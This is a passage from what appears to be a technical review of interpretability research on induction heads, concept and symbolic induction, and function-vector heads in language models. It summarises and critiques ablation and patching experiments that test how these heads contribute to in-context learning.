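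The test used 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations. For the seven non-grammatical relations, Ren and colleagues replaced each entity with a single capital letter, because entities often span several tokens, and removed the most common function words. For each pair of related tokens, a source and a target, they looked for later positions where a head attended to the source more than 2.2 times as much as to any other token. At those positions, they scored the head's output as in Bansal and colleagues' copying score, but for the target instead of the attended token. The average over positions and pairs is the head's relation index. The published formula applies the OV circuit to the current token instead of the attended one, which is probably a notation error.

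The best heads had a relation index of nearly 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat less for modifiers. When Ren and colleagues replaced the target with the tenth token of the text, every head scored below 0.1. Each of the seven other relations involved 5 to 15 heads, and some heads worked both from source to target and from target to source.

A head can have a high relation index without being an induction head as defined so far, because the current token doesn't have to match anything. The baseline is also weak. Related words tend to be close together, so a head that attends to a word and raises the logits of its neighbours could score well without representing any relation. A nearby but unrelated word would have been a better comparison than the tenth token.

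Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and found that some heads' relation indexes began to rise around when the model started to label few-shot examples correctly. They infer that these heads play a crucial role in in-context learning. The timing alone can't establish this, and they did not test it by removing the heads.

### Patching whole words

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that some heads copy tokens and others copy meanings. The model comes from the psychology of reading, in which people can read a word by sounding out its letters or by recognising it as a whole. Some patients with brain injuries lose only the first ability, and one of them read "canary" as "parrot". Feucht and colleagues propose that language models have token induction heads, which copy the next token verbatim, and concept induction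 heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

To tell them apart, they use words that span several tokens, such as "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies only the next token can help with "w" but has no reason to help with "ax" as well. The test for concept copying works as follows:

1. Write some random tokens followed by the word, then a line break, then the same random tokens followed by only "w". This is the clean prompt.
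2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears.
3. Run the clean prompt and record a head's output at the last random token, just before the final "w".
4. Run the corrupted prompt with that output patched in at the same position.
5. Measure how much the patch raises the probability of "ax" after the final "w".

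If $c_1, c_2, \dots$ are the tokens of a word $c$, and $C$ is the set of test words, then the concept-copying score of a head is

$\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(c_2) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(c_2)\right]$

For the token-copying score, they replace the words with sequences $r$ of random tokens from a set $R$, and measure the effect on the very next token:

$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\left[P_{\text{patched}}(r_1) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(r_1)\right]$

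They used 1,024 names and other entities from a standard dataset, and tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. Few heads ranked highly on both scores. Across all heads, the two scores were negatively correlated in three of the models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B.

As a check, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second of several random tokens. The largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real words, so the concept heads don't simply copy several tokens at once.

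The concept-copying effects are tiny, however. The top head in Llama-2-7B raises the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, and its score is about ten times that of the next head. Researchers can use the scores to rank heads for further experiments, but the scores are weak evidence of how much any one head matters.

The concept score also favours earlier layers. The head writes its output one position before the final "w", so a head in a later layer has to carry the information forward before it can affect "ax". A head in the last layer therefore always scores zero. This may partly explain why Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in early-middle layers, while token heads were more scattered and more often in late layers.

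### Attention to the end of a word

The two kinds of head also tend to attend to different tokens. Llama-2-7B splits "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When it is about to repeat the word, its top token heads attend to "window", while its top concept heads attend to "ane", the first position at which the model has processed the whole word.

Feucht and colleagues measure this with a last-token matching score. The score is the average attention from the token before a repeated word to the last token of the word's earlier copy, for words of two to five tokens. They compare this score with the usual prefix-matching score on random tokens, and use value-weighted attention for both.

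In Llama-2-7B, token-copying scores correlate with prefix matching at 0.63, and concept-copying scores correlate with last-token matching at 0.44. The correlations are significant in all four models, but 0.44 is not high enough to identify concept heads from attention alone. One reason may be that a head can treat "window" and "p" together as a word if the model has already predicted the rest of the word, and attention to "p" doesn't count towards the last-token matching score.

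### Removing one route at a time

The ablations are more convincing than the scores. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words, followed by a second list with the first nine answers filled in, and the models had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the answers were English translations from one of five languages, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In the "nonsense" task, the models had to copy random tokens. They replaced the outputs of the top token heads or top concept heads with their averages, and tested 1,024 prompts per task.

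In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | little effect |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | little effect | accuracy falls |
| Copying English words | little effect | little effect |
| Capitalising English words | little effect | little effect |

Removing the token heads ruins nonsense copying but spares translation. So even if translation is a harder task that suffers first from any damage, difficulty alone can't explain the pattern. English copying survives both ablations, presumably because either group of heads can do it.

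The separation is weaker for single-token words. Removing concept heads impairs translation of these words less, so token heads may be able to help when the next token is the whole word.

The two groups of heads are less clearly separated in the other models. In Llama-3-8B, capitalisation seems to use both groups. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the concept heads also damages nonsense copying. The separation is weakest in Pythia-6.9B, where removing the token heads also harms translation, synonyms and antonyms.

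Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but suggest that the two groups may not have fully separated because Pythia had less training. It trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2-7B, 4 trillion for OLMo-2-7B and at least 15 trillion for Llama-3-8B. The models differ in many other ways, so running the same ablations on an OLMo-2 checkpoint from early in training would be a fairer test.

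### Paraphrasing instead of copying

When Feucht and colleagues removed the top 32 token heads from Llama-2-7B, about 3% of its heads, the model paraphrased a sentence from a Vladimir Nabokov novel that it would normally have copied. It changed "to" to "on" in the phrase "my comments to his lines", moved several phrases and left out "not without pleasure", but kept most of the meaning.

Llama-3-8B similarly rewrote a short Python program, replacing a loop that selects every second item of a list with an equivalent single expression. The other three models did not produce a correct rewrite. Pythia's version of the Nabokov sentence was also much further from the original, although it copied more faithfully when the researchers removed only 16 heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from.

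We would expect this if the concept heads still carried the meaning after the token heads were removed. But these are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 token heads because doing so changed the wording without stopping the copying altogether.

With 32 token heads removed, OLMo-2 and Pythia produced none of the English words when they had to write out the whole second vocabulary list from the beginning. The same kind of ablation had left English copying largely intact in the main test, but there the prompt already contained nine correct answers. The remaining heads may be much better at continuing a copy than at starting one.

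### What the concept heads carry

The translation results suggest that concept heads carry something more general than a word's spelling. To test this, Feucht and colleagues took the concept heads' outputs while Llama-2-7B was translating a word from Spanish to Italian, and patched them into a run that was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then tended to output the Spanish word's meaning in Chinese. For example, when the Spanish word meant "child", the model output the Chinese word for "child".

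The effect was strongest with the top 80 concept heads. Patching function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one did the opposite, changing the output language to English while keeping the meaning. But function-vector patching did not switch the language from Chinese to Italian in the first pair of prompts, so meaning and language do not separate as cleanly in every set of languages.

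Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the weights of the same heads to separate meaning from spelling. They added up the OV matrices of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7B and multiplied each word's residual-stream vector by the sum. They then tested analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, where the nearest word should be Beijing. Accuracy rose from 47% with the original vectors to 80% with the transformed ones.

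The token heads' matrices worked better for changes in spelling, such as getting "dancing" from "dance" given the pair "code" and "coding". The transformations also worked about as well when reduced to 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions. The results support the view that the two groups of heads read and write different information. They do not show whether the heads use different rules to decide where to attend, because the experiment leaves out their QK circuits.

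### Heads that do both, or change jobs

The two groups partly overlap. In Llama-2-7B, head 11.2 has the third-highest token-copying score but also attends considerably to the last tokens of words. Head 13.23 is a concept head that also attends to the next token, with a prefix-matching score of about 0.20. In every model, a few heads rank in the top 64 on both causal scores. The overlap near the top of the rankings is greater in OLMo-2 and Pythia than in the Llama models.

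Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. The three heads in Anthropic's model fit this suggestion. The ablations show that the model can lose one ability and keep the other, which requires only that *most* of the important heads specialise.

Some heads may also change function during training. Feucht and colleagues tracked the four highest-scoring heads of each kind through OLMo-2's training and found that some heads that became concept heads had high token-copying scores first. This suggests that concept induction can develop out of token induction. The pattern was less clear in Pythia, and a few heads from one model aren't enough to tell how common it is.

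### The same split in pronouns

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) looked for concept copying and token copying in a different task. A text introduces a technician as "he" and a customer as "she", and the model must then choose a pronoun for the technician. They treat retrieving the technician's pronoun as concept copying and repeating the most recent pronoun as token copying.

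Removing 11 heads linked to concept copying cut OLMo-2-1B's accuracy from 94% to 16%. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing 29 such heads cut it from 88% to 30%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy by at most seven percentage points in each of the six models. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception, losing only four points whether the removed heads were linked to concept copying or chosen at random.

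Token copying seemed to involve many more heads, each with a small effect. But removing a single "token" head from Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on texts where the model had often chosen the wrong pronoun. Trinley and colleagues conclude that token copying and meaning copying compete.

The ablations show that a few heads matter a great deal for this task, but the way Trinley and colleagues identified them makes their link to concept induction less certain. They swapped the order of the sentences about the technician and the customer, then patched each head's output from one version into the other. A head that always retrieved the technician's pronoun should write nearly the same thing in both versions, so patching it would have little effect. The highest-scoring heads must therefore respond somehow to sentence order. Running the "waxwing" test on these heads would show whether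 they are the same ones that copy whole words.

### Symbolic induction heads

Some patterns depend on the positions of words rather than on the specific words or their meanings. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B on sequences of random words with the form ABA or ABB. After "lamp river lamp" and "seven cloth seven", for example, the model should complete "wolf green" with "wolf". With two examples in the prompt, the model was right 95% of the time.

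Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of heads do this in sequence:

- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words within each example and record whether the last one repeats the first or the second.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, attend from the end of the prompt to the last words of the earlier examples and predict which of the two words should be repeated.
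- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the actual word in the incomplete example.

To find the first two groups, they patched heads between prompts that follow different rules but have the same correct answer. A shortened example is "lamp river lamp, seven cloth" and "river lamp lamp, cloth seven". Both should end in "seven", the first word of the final pair in the first prompt and the second word in the other. If a head carries the literal word, patching it from the second prompt into the first should leave the answer as "seven". If it carries the rule "repeat the second word", the answer should change to "cloth".

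With $f$ for the original logits and $f^*$ for the logits after patching, the score is

$\left[f^*(\text{cloth}) - f^*(\text{seven})\right] - \left[f(\text{cloth}) - f(\text{seven})\right]$

If "cloth" starts 5 below "seven" and ends up 1 above it, the score is 6. Removing the highest-scoring heads from any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. In a control that removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, the probability fell that far only after almost all the heads were gone.

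Scores for symbolic induction hardly correlate with prefix-matching scores across the model's heads ($r = 0.13$), so Yang and colleagues conclude that different heads perform the two kinds of induction. The low correlation is good evidence against a general overlap, but a few heads could still do both without raising it much. The template-matching head in Anthropic's model, which has a prefix-matching score of 0.94, may be an example.

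The correlation with function-vector scores is much higher, at 0.82, and Yang and colleagues regard the two sets of heads as essentially the same. However, they measured both scores on ABA and ABB problems, so the overlap could be smaller on other tasks. The symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads are also not perfectly abstract, since their outputs still contain some information about the particular words in the prompt.

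A model can solve this kind of problem without symbolic induction heads. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models with the architecture of GPT-2 small only on ABA and ABB sequences, with one example per prompt. Three heads in the first layer became symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads formed. The models kept the two candidate words in separate directions of the residual stream, then rotated those directions according to the rule so that the right word reached the output.

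To test whether a model used an abstract rule, Li and Webb swapped its average ABA and ABB activations at the last word of the example and counted how often its answer changed to match the swapped rule. In models trained on two rules, the answer changed this way 0% of the time with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100 and nearly 100% with 500 or more. Training on ten rules instead of two raised the rate for 100 tokens from 5% to 95%. Even a network without attention reached 100% when the training data was varied enough.

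A model's ability to follow an abstract pattern is therefore weak evidence that it performs induction over symbols. Li and Webb suspect that a model develops symbolic induction heads only if it encounters a wider variety of rules, and more uncertainty about which one applies, than their small models did.

### One algorithm with more abstract inputs

Separate heads for tokens and concepts could still use the same algorithm. Both groups could find an earlier match, attend to what followed it and copy that, with one group comparing tokens and the other comparing meanings. Olsson and colleagues suggested two versions of this idea. In one, induction heads run a general matching algorithm that produces literal copying when the text repeats exactly. In the other, a head copies literally when it works from its most direct inputs, and more abstractly when earlier layers have given it a richer representation.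 For example, those layers might represent a word the same way in English and French.

The best evidence for heads that copy meaning comes from the "Aunt Sally" and rhyming examples in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the heads work much like the toy mechanism but use a more abstract key.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) describes another mix of abstract matching and literal copying. It uses 16 of a model's 1,024 heads, which attend to distant parts of novels, to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. In about a tenth of cases, the heads correctly chose a different occurrence from the one that matching the preceding tokens would select. The occurrence they chose usually had no preceding token in common with the current position, so the heads must have used other information about the content.

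The symbolic heads also resemble the toy mechanism, since earlier heads label positions and later heads attend to those positions. But Yang and colleagues tested each group of heads separately, and did not test whether symbolic induction heads use the labels to find the positions.

A direct test would start with a head that copies both tokens and meanings, such as head 11.2 in Llama-2-7B. Researchers could remove the contributions of earlier MLP layers from its queries and keys, leaving only the token embeddings and the outputs of previous-token heads. If the head still copied random tokens but no longer attended to the ends of words, richer inputs would probably explain its ability to copy meanings. If it lost both abilities, the test would be inconclusive, because even matching exact tokens may depend on the version of a token's identity that the first MLP layer writes.

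## What removing induction heads does to in-context learning

If induction heads account for most in-context learning, removing them should destroy most of it. Olsson and colleagues could run this test only on their small models. In more than 50,000 trials across many points in training, they removed a single head and measured the change in token-loss difference. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the time they began to form until the end of training. In small models with MLP layers, the heads clearly contributed, but Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that the heads accounted for most of it as only medium.

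*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports similar results for small models with MLPs. It sets the output of the single top induction head to zero in each of eight open models and compares how much this harms copying with the harm from removing random heads. Removing the top induction head did clearly more harm than removing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP layer next to the head did about as much harm, or more.

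Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for large models correlational. Induction heads form at about the same time as the token-loss difference improves, and many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones. But they pointed out that the formation of induction heads and the improvement could have a common cause. For example, a model might learn at that point to combine information across layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. Later researchers have tried to settle the question by removing heads from larger models, mostly measuring the effect on few-shot accuracy.

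### Pruning OPT-66B

Bansal and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by finding out which heads OPT-66B could do without. The model has too many heads to remove and test individually, so they estimated the importance of each head from gradients:

$I_h = \mathbb{E}\left|A_h^T \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_h}\right|$

Here $A_h$ is the head's output and $L$ is the loss on the correct answer. The product approximates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero. They then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the least important, and tested the model on 14 question-answering and reasoning tasks with zero, one or five examples in the prompt.

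Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the attention heads were removed. A much smaller share of the MLP layers could be removed without much loss of accuracy, about 20% when the prompt had no examples and only about 10% when it did. The same heads tended to be important for different tasks, and they often included heads with high prefix-matching scores.

This overlap is weak evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning, because Bansal and colleagues never removed only the induction heads. Their importance scores also measure much more than the use of examples. The rankings for one-shot and five-shot prompts correlate at 0.41, but the rankings for zero-shot and few-shot prompts correlate almost as well, at 0.37 to 0.39. Many of the important heads must therefore help with reading the question or recalling facts. Heads important for few-shot prompts generally had higher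 prefix-matching scores than heads important for zero-shot prompts, which is the most relevant finding.

### Removing the top heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova removed induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages over ordinary text. They chose the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, which is 10 or 31 heads in Llama-3-8B and 23 or 69 in InternLM2-20B. As a control, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

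Their main tasks use patterns that a model is unlikely to know from training. In the Repetition task, for example, the model sees "X H X H" labelled "Foo" and "Z E W F" labelled "Bar", and must label a new sequence. In Recursion, the pattern looks like "V D D D", and in Centre-embedding like "X B V B X". The word-pair tasks use categories, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Without examples, the models score about 50% on the two-label tasks, the same as guessing. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

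| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
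| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

The largest drop from removing 1% of heads is 31.6 percentage points, on Repetition in Llama-3-8B. Crosbie and Shutova round this to 32% in their summary. With 3% removed, Llama-3-8B does little better than chance on all three letter tasks. InternLM2-20B holds up better with the same share of its heads removed.

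*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) scores Llama-3.1-8B separately on sequences with and without a pattern. Removing one top induction head had little effect on sequences with a pattern, but removing more than three left the model unable to detect the pattern. On the letter tasks, removing three heads seems to have improved accuracy on sequences without a pattern. The damaged model may be labeling nearly every sequence as patternless rather than guessing, which would also give an accuracy near 50% on a balanced test.

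Crosbie and Shutova also used seven standard language tasks, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, and measured a model's gain from examples as its ten-shot accuracy minus its zero-shot accuracy. Removing the top 1% of heads in Llama-3-8B reduced this gain by 63.8% on a task about whether a sentence is subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On the sentiment task SST-2, the reduction was 113%, so the model did slightly worse with ten examples than with none.

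These percentages can exaggerate the damage when the original gain is small. If examples raise accuracy from 85% to 90%, a five-point loss erases 100% of the gain. But comparing against zero-shot accuracy still helps separate the use of examples from general competence. Removing induction heads hurt ten-shot accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy on almost every task, and removing random heads did not produce this pattern.

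### Blocking attention to earlier answers

Crosbie and Shutova tested whether the damage came from losing the induction pattern itself by keeping the heads but stopping them from attending to certain tokens, a method called attention knockout. They set the attention score to $-\infty$ wherever a token would attend to one that had followed another token of its own category. For example, a head at the name of a fruit could no longer attend to words that had followed other fruits, and a head at a colon could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons.

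In Llama-3-8B, blocking the pattern in the top 1% of heads lowered ten-shot accuracy on Repetition by 26.0 points, close to the 31.6 points from removing the heads. In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing the heads did. With the top 3% of heads, blocking lowered it by 26.9 points and removal by 15.6.

Crosbie and Shutova conclude that the heads depend on the induction pattern. But the result for InternLM2-20B could also be a side effect of the method. A blocked head attends to other tokens instead and may write misleading information, which is probably more harmful than contributing only its average output, as a removed head does.

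The blocked pattern also covers more than literal induction. At the final colon of a prompt, a head that matches only the current token should attend equally to every earlier label, whether "Foo" or "Bar". It would need more information to favour the correct one, as the top head in Llama-3-8B did in an example that Crosbie and Shutova plotted. The test is therefore good evidence that these heads need to attend to the labels, but not that they find the right label by prefix matching. Function-vector heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so blocking attention to the labels would disable any that were in the selected group.

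### The function-vector score

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li et al., 2023) found that a small number of attention heads write a vector that represents the task shown in a prompt. If the prompt contains pairs of opposites, for example, the vector represents something like "give the opposite". When researchers add this vector to the residual stream in a prompt with no examples, the model often gives the opposite of the word in that prompt.

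On six tasks, adding the vector raised zero-shot accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama-2-70B. These figures count only questions the models could answer correctly with ten examples.

To find the heads that write the vector, Todd and colleagues tested whether each head's output could restore a task that the prompt no longer demonstrated:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples of a task $t$, and average the output of head $a$ at the last token. Call this average $\bar{a}^t$.
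2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$, replacing the head's output at the last token with $\bar{a}^t$.
4. Measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer $y$.

The function-vector score is

$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$

averaged over prompts and tasks, where $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives to $y$. Suppose that, after the answers have been shuffled, the model gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 as the opposite of "hot". If replacing one head's output raises this to 0.13, the head scores 0.03 on that prompt.

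A function-vector head's attention to example answers can look like prefix matching, because each answer follows an earlier copy of the same separator. But Todd and colleagues found that some of these heads don't show prefix matching on repeated tokens in other contexts.

Yin and Steinhardt calculated a prefix-matching score and a function-vector score for every head in their 12 models. Function-vector heads tend to score fairly high on prefix matching, and in most models the top induction heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for function-vector scores. Removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores is therefore likely to remove some heads that also carry task information.

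### Sparing one kind of head while removing the other

Yin and Steinhardt first repeated the usual experiment. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured few-shot accuracy with ten examples on 19 tasks that they had not used to calculate the function-vector scores. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads. The gap between function-vector heads and induction heads narrowed as they removed more heads, probably because the two groups increasingly overlapped.

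They then added a rule they call exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function-vector score and took the next head on the list instead. When removing function-vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for induction score in the same way.

This changed the result for induction heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing them lowered few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it substantially, even though the strongest induction heads remained. The gap grew with model size, and in the smallest model, Pythia-70M, removing either kind of head had about the same effect. The findings also held when Yin and Steinhardt replaced head outputs with zeros or with the output of another head.

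This is a strong objection to Crosbie and Shutova's conclusion that induction heads are fundamental to few-shot learning. Their top 1% and 3% of heads may include function-vector heads, and they did not measure function-vector scores. But Yin and Steinhardt did not study Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B, so their experiment does not show that function-vector heads explain the damage in those models.

Their comparison also favours function-vector heads, because it selects them for their causal effect on few-shot answers and then measures few-shot answers. It selects induction heads by their prefix-matching score, which measures only where they attend on random tokens. Using separate tasks for selection and testing prevents the most obvious circularity, but the tasks are similar. Selecting both groups by their causal effects would be fairer.

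Feucht and colleagues did select heads by their causal effect on copying, and their results are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's. Translation, synonym and antonym tasks depended much more on concept induction heads than on token induction heads. Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept induction heads may be more broadly relevant to in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's finding therefore probably doesn't depend entirely on how they chose the heads, at least in Llama-2-7B.

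The function-vector heads that the experiment left in place also score fairly high on prefix matching, so a model that keeps them may keep much of its ability to match a new question with earlier examples. The experiment is good evidence that large models can do without the heads that specialise in literal induction, but much weaker evidence that matching plays no part in few-shot learning.

### Why the choice of measure reverses the ranking

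Yin and Steinhardt found a different ranking of the two head types when they measured token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy. In models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either type had little more effect than removing random heads.

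Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, help explain the reversal. They removed 9% of the heads from models with about 3 billion parameters, also with exclusion, and plotted the rise in loss at each position in the text. Removing function-vector heads raised loss by a nearly constant amount after the first few tokens. Removing induction heads raised it less at early positions, but the effect grew with position, as one would expect if more context gives a head more to copy.

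Token-loss difference is the loss early in the context minus the loss late in the context, so it doesn't change when removing heads raises both losses equally. Suppose that removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.20 nats at both token 50 and token 500. The token-loss difference stays the same, although the model's predictions are worse. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at token 50 and 0.15 nats at token 500, the difference falls by 0.10 nats, even though the loss rises less at both tokens than it did when function-vector heads were removed.

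In the standard model that Kapl and colleagues trained, removing function-vector heads raised the loss more, even on late tokens, but removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more. If removing a head greatly reduces the token-loss difference, then that head becomes more useful as the context grows, but it doesn't necessarily matter more for predicting text than a head whose removal leaves the difference unchanged.

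### Grown and looped models

Kapl and colleagues were mainly interested in whether building a model differently changes how it uses context. They compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens:

- a standard model with 36 separate layers
- a grown model, which starts with four layers and repeatedly copies a block of four until it has 36
- a looped model, which applies one block of eight layers twice, so that it runs 36 layers with the parameters of 28

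In all three models (standard, grown and looped), removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for token-loss difference. This replicates Yin and Steinhardt's main result in newly trained models. But when Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of the induction heads, the grown and looped models lost more on both measures than the standard model. In these two models, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads on late tokens.

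The grown model may depend more on induction heads partly because its construction duplicates them. Its top heads finish training with higher prefix-matching scores than the standard model's. That can't be the whole explanation, because the looped model's top heads score about the same as the standard model's.

Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at this size, so some of the differences could be due to chance. In the few-shot test, they replaced the heads' outputs only at the end of the prompt and during the answer, which left intact anything the heads do while the model processes the examples. If induction heads help with that processing, the test would underestimate their importance in all three models.

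### When the answer is already in the prompt

The choice of task may matter as much as the choice of measure. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the right label always appears in the prompt, so the model can select it and copy it. In a task such as naming capitals, the answer is usually a word that the examples don't contain.

Bajaj and colleagues tested models on a purely copying few-shot task. The prompt shows nine lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy of itself, and then a tenth list for the model to repeat. They measured how often the model, after recalling one letter, went on to the next letter in the list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did so 98% of the time. Removing the top 50 induction heads lowered the rate to 28%, while removing 50 other heads lowered it to 90%.

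Induction heads clearly matter here, although the task is few-shot. But the results are noisy. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 54% after removing 25 induction heads and 46% after removing 25 random heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate was 25% after removing 100 induction heads but fell to zero after removing 100 random heads.

Bajaj and colleagues also gave models 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of the 251st. They then measured the probability that the models gave to the 252nd word coming next, averaged over 5,000 different orders. Even intact models gave this word a low probability. The highest among the base models was about 7%, in Gemma-2-9B. Removing 20 induction heads from that model lowered the probability to about 5%, and removing 30 lowered it to 0.2%.

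Removing random heads usually raised the probability, which Bajaj and colleagues suggest may mean that some heads normally compete with induction. But in base Gemma, removing 100 random heads also reduced it, to about 0.5%. The results for the largest random groups look unreliable because, in the other three base models, the figures for 150, 200, 250 and 300 heads alternate exactly between two values, which is hard to explain if each group was larger than the last.

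The distinction between copying an answer and producing a new one could explain much of the disagreement. Induction heads might be essential when the answer is in the prompt, while function-vector heads matter more when the model has to work it out. Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks include both kinds, and four of them test binding, where the model has to recall which property the prompt gave to which object or person. Averaging over all 19 could hide a larger effect of induction heads on these four.

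A good test would be to repeat Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, removing induction heads but leaving the top function-vector heads in place. If performance still dropped sharply, literal induction heads would be important for at least some kinds of few-shot learning. If performance no longer dropped, the original drops probably came from removing heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. No one appears to have published this experiment.

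### Heads that blur the distinction

Some heads connect to earlier heads the way induction heads do, but carry a function instead of a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". The model learns from the examples to add one to its answers. With six heads removed, it scored 100% on standard addition and 0% on the add-one version. Each of the six heads contributes a different part of the "add one" function.

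With the heads removed, the model could still do arithmetic and lost only the new rule, which is unusually clean evidence that a few heads carry what a model has learned from its examples. The paper finds that the circuit is structured like the one behind ordinary induction, and connects the heads with function-vector heads. A similar mechanism appeared in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Function vectors may also overlap with the symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama-3-70B. These heads predict whether A or B comes next in a pattern such as ABA or ABB, but not which word A or B stands for. In that model, function-vector scores and symbolic-induction scores were highly correlated. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests the connection causally in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy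 from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB. Adding random vectors of the same size reduced accuracy to 0.5%.

The paper then removed seven symbolic induction heads while adding the function vector. Accuracy on ABB stayed at 89%, which suggests that the vector can fully replace their contribution there. On ABA, accuracy fell to 65%, so the replacement was only partial. Removing the nine retrieval heads, which fetch the word itself, reduced accuracy to 13% on ABA and 29% on ABB. The function vector can supply the rule, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to find the word that fits it.

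If function-vector heads perform an abstract kind of induction, the dispute over which heads are responsible for few-shot learning is partly about definitions. Olsson and colleagues' broader hypothesis included heads that match and copy similar items, not just identical tokens. Yin and Steinhardt's experiment counts against literal induction heads as the main source of few-shot accuracy in large models, but it doesn't rule out the broader version. Testing the broader version would require a way to score heads for abstract matching without relying on whether they help with few-shot answers.

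Function-vector heads also differ in their effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selects heads that are sensitive to the labels in the examples and finds that some of them work against correct predictions in three Pythia models. Removing both kinds together combines the damage from losing the helpful heads with the gains from losing the others, so the total effect may underestimate how much the helpful heads contribute.

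Induction heads can also depend on heads that the prefix-matching score would not select. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* studies sequences where the next token depends on a hidden context as well as on the current token. In Qwen2.5 models, removing a single "context matching" head made a later induction head much worse at attending to the right continuation. Removing groups of context-matching heads lowered accuracy far more than removing random heads. An experiment that removes only the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores would not measure this contribution, and the remaining heads may also compensate for the removed ones.

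### Removing induction heads during training

Removing a head from a trained model shows whether the model uses it, but not whether the model could have learned the task without it. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. This matters because some function-vector heads begin as induction heads.

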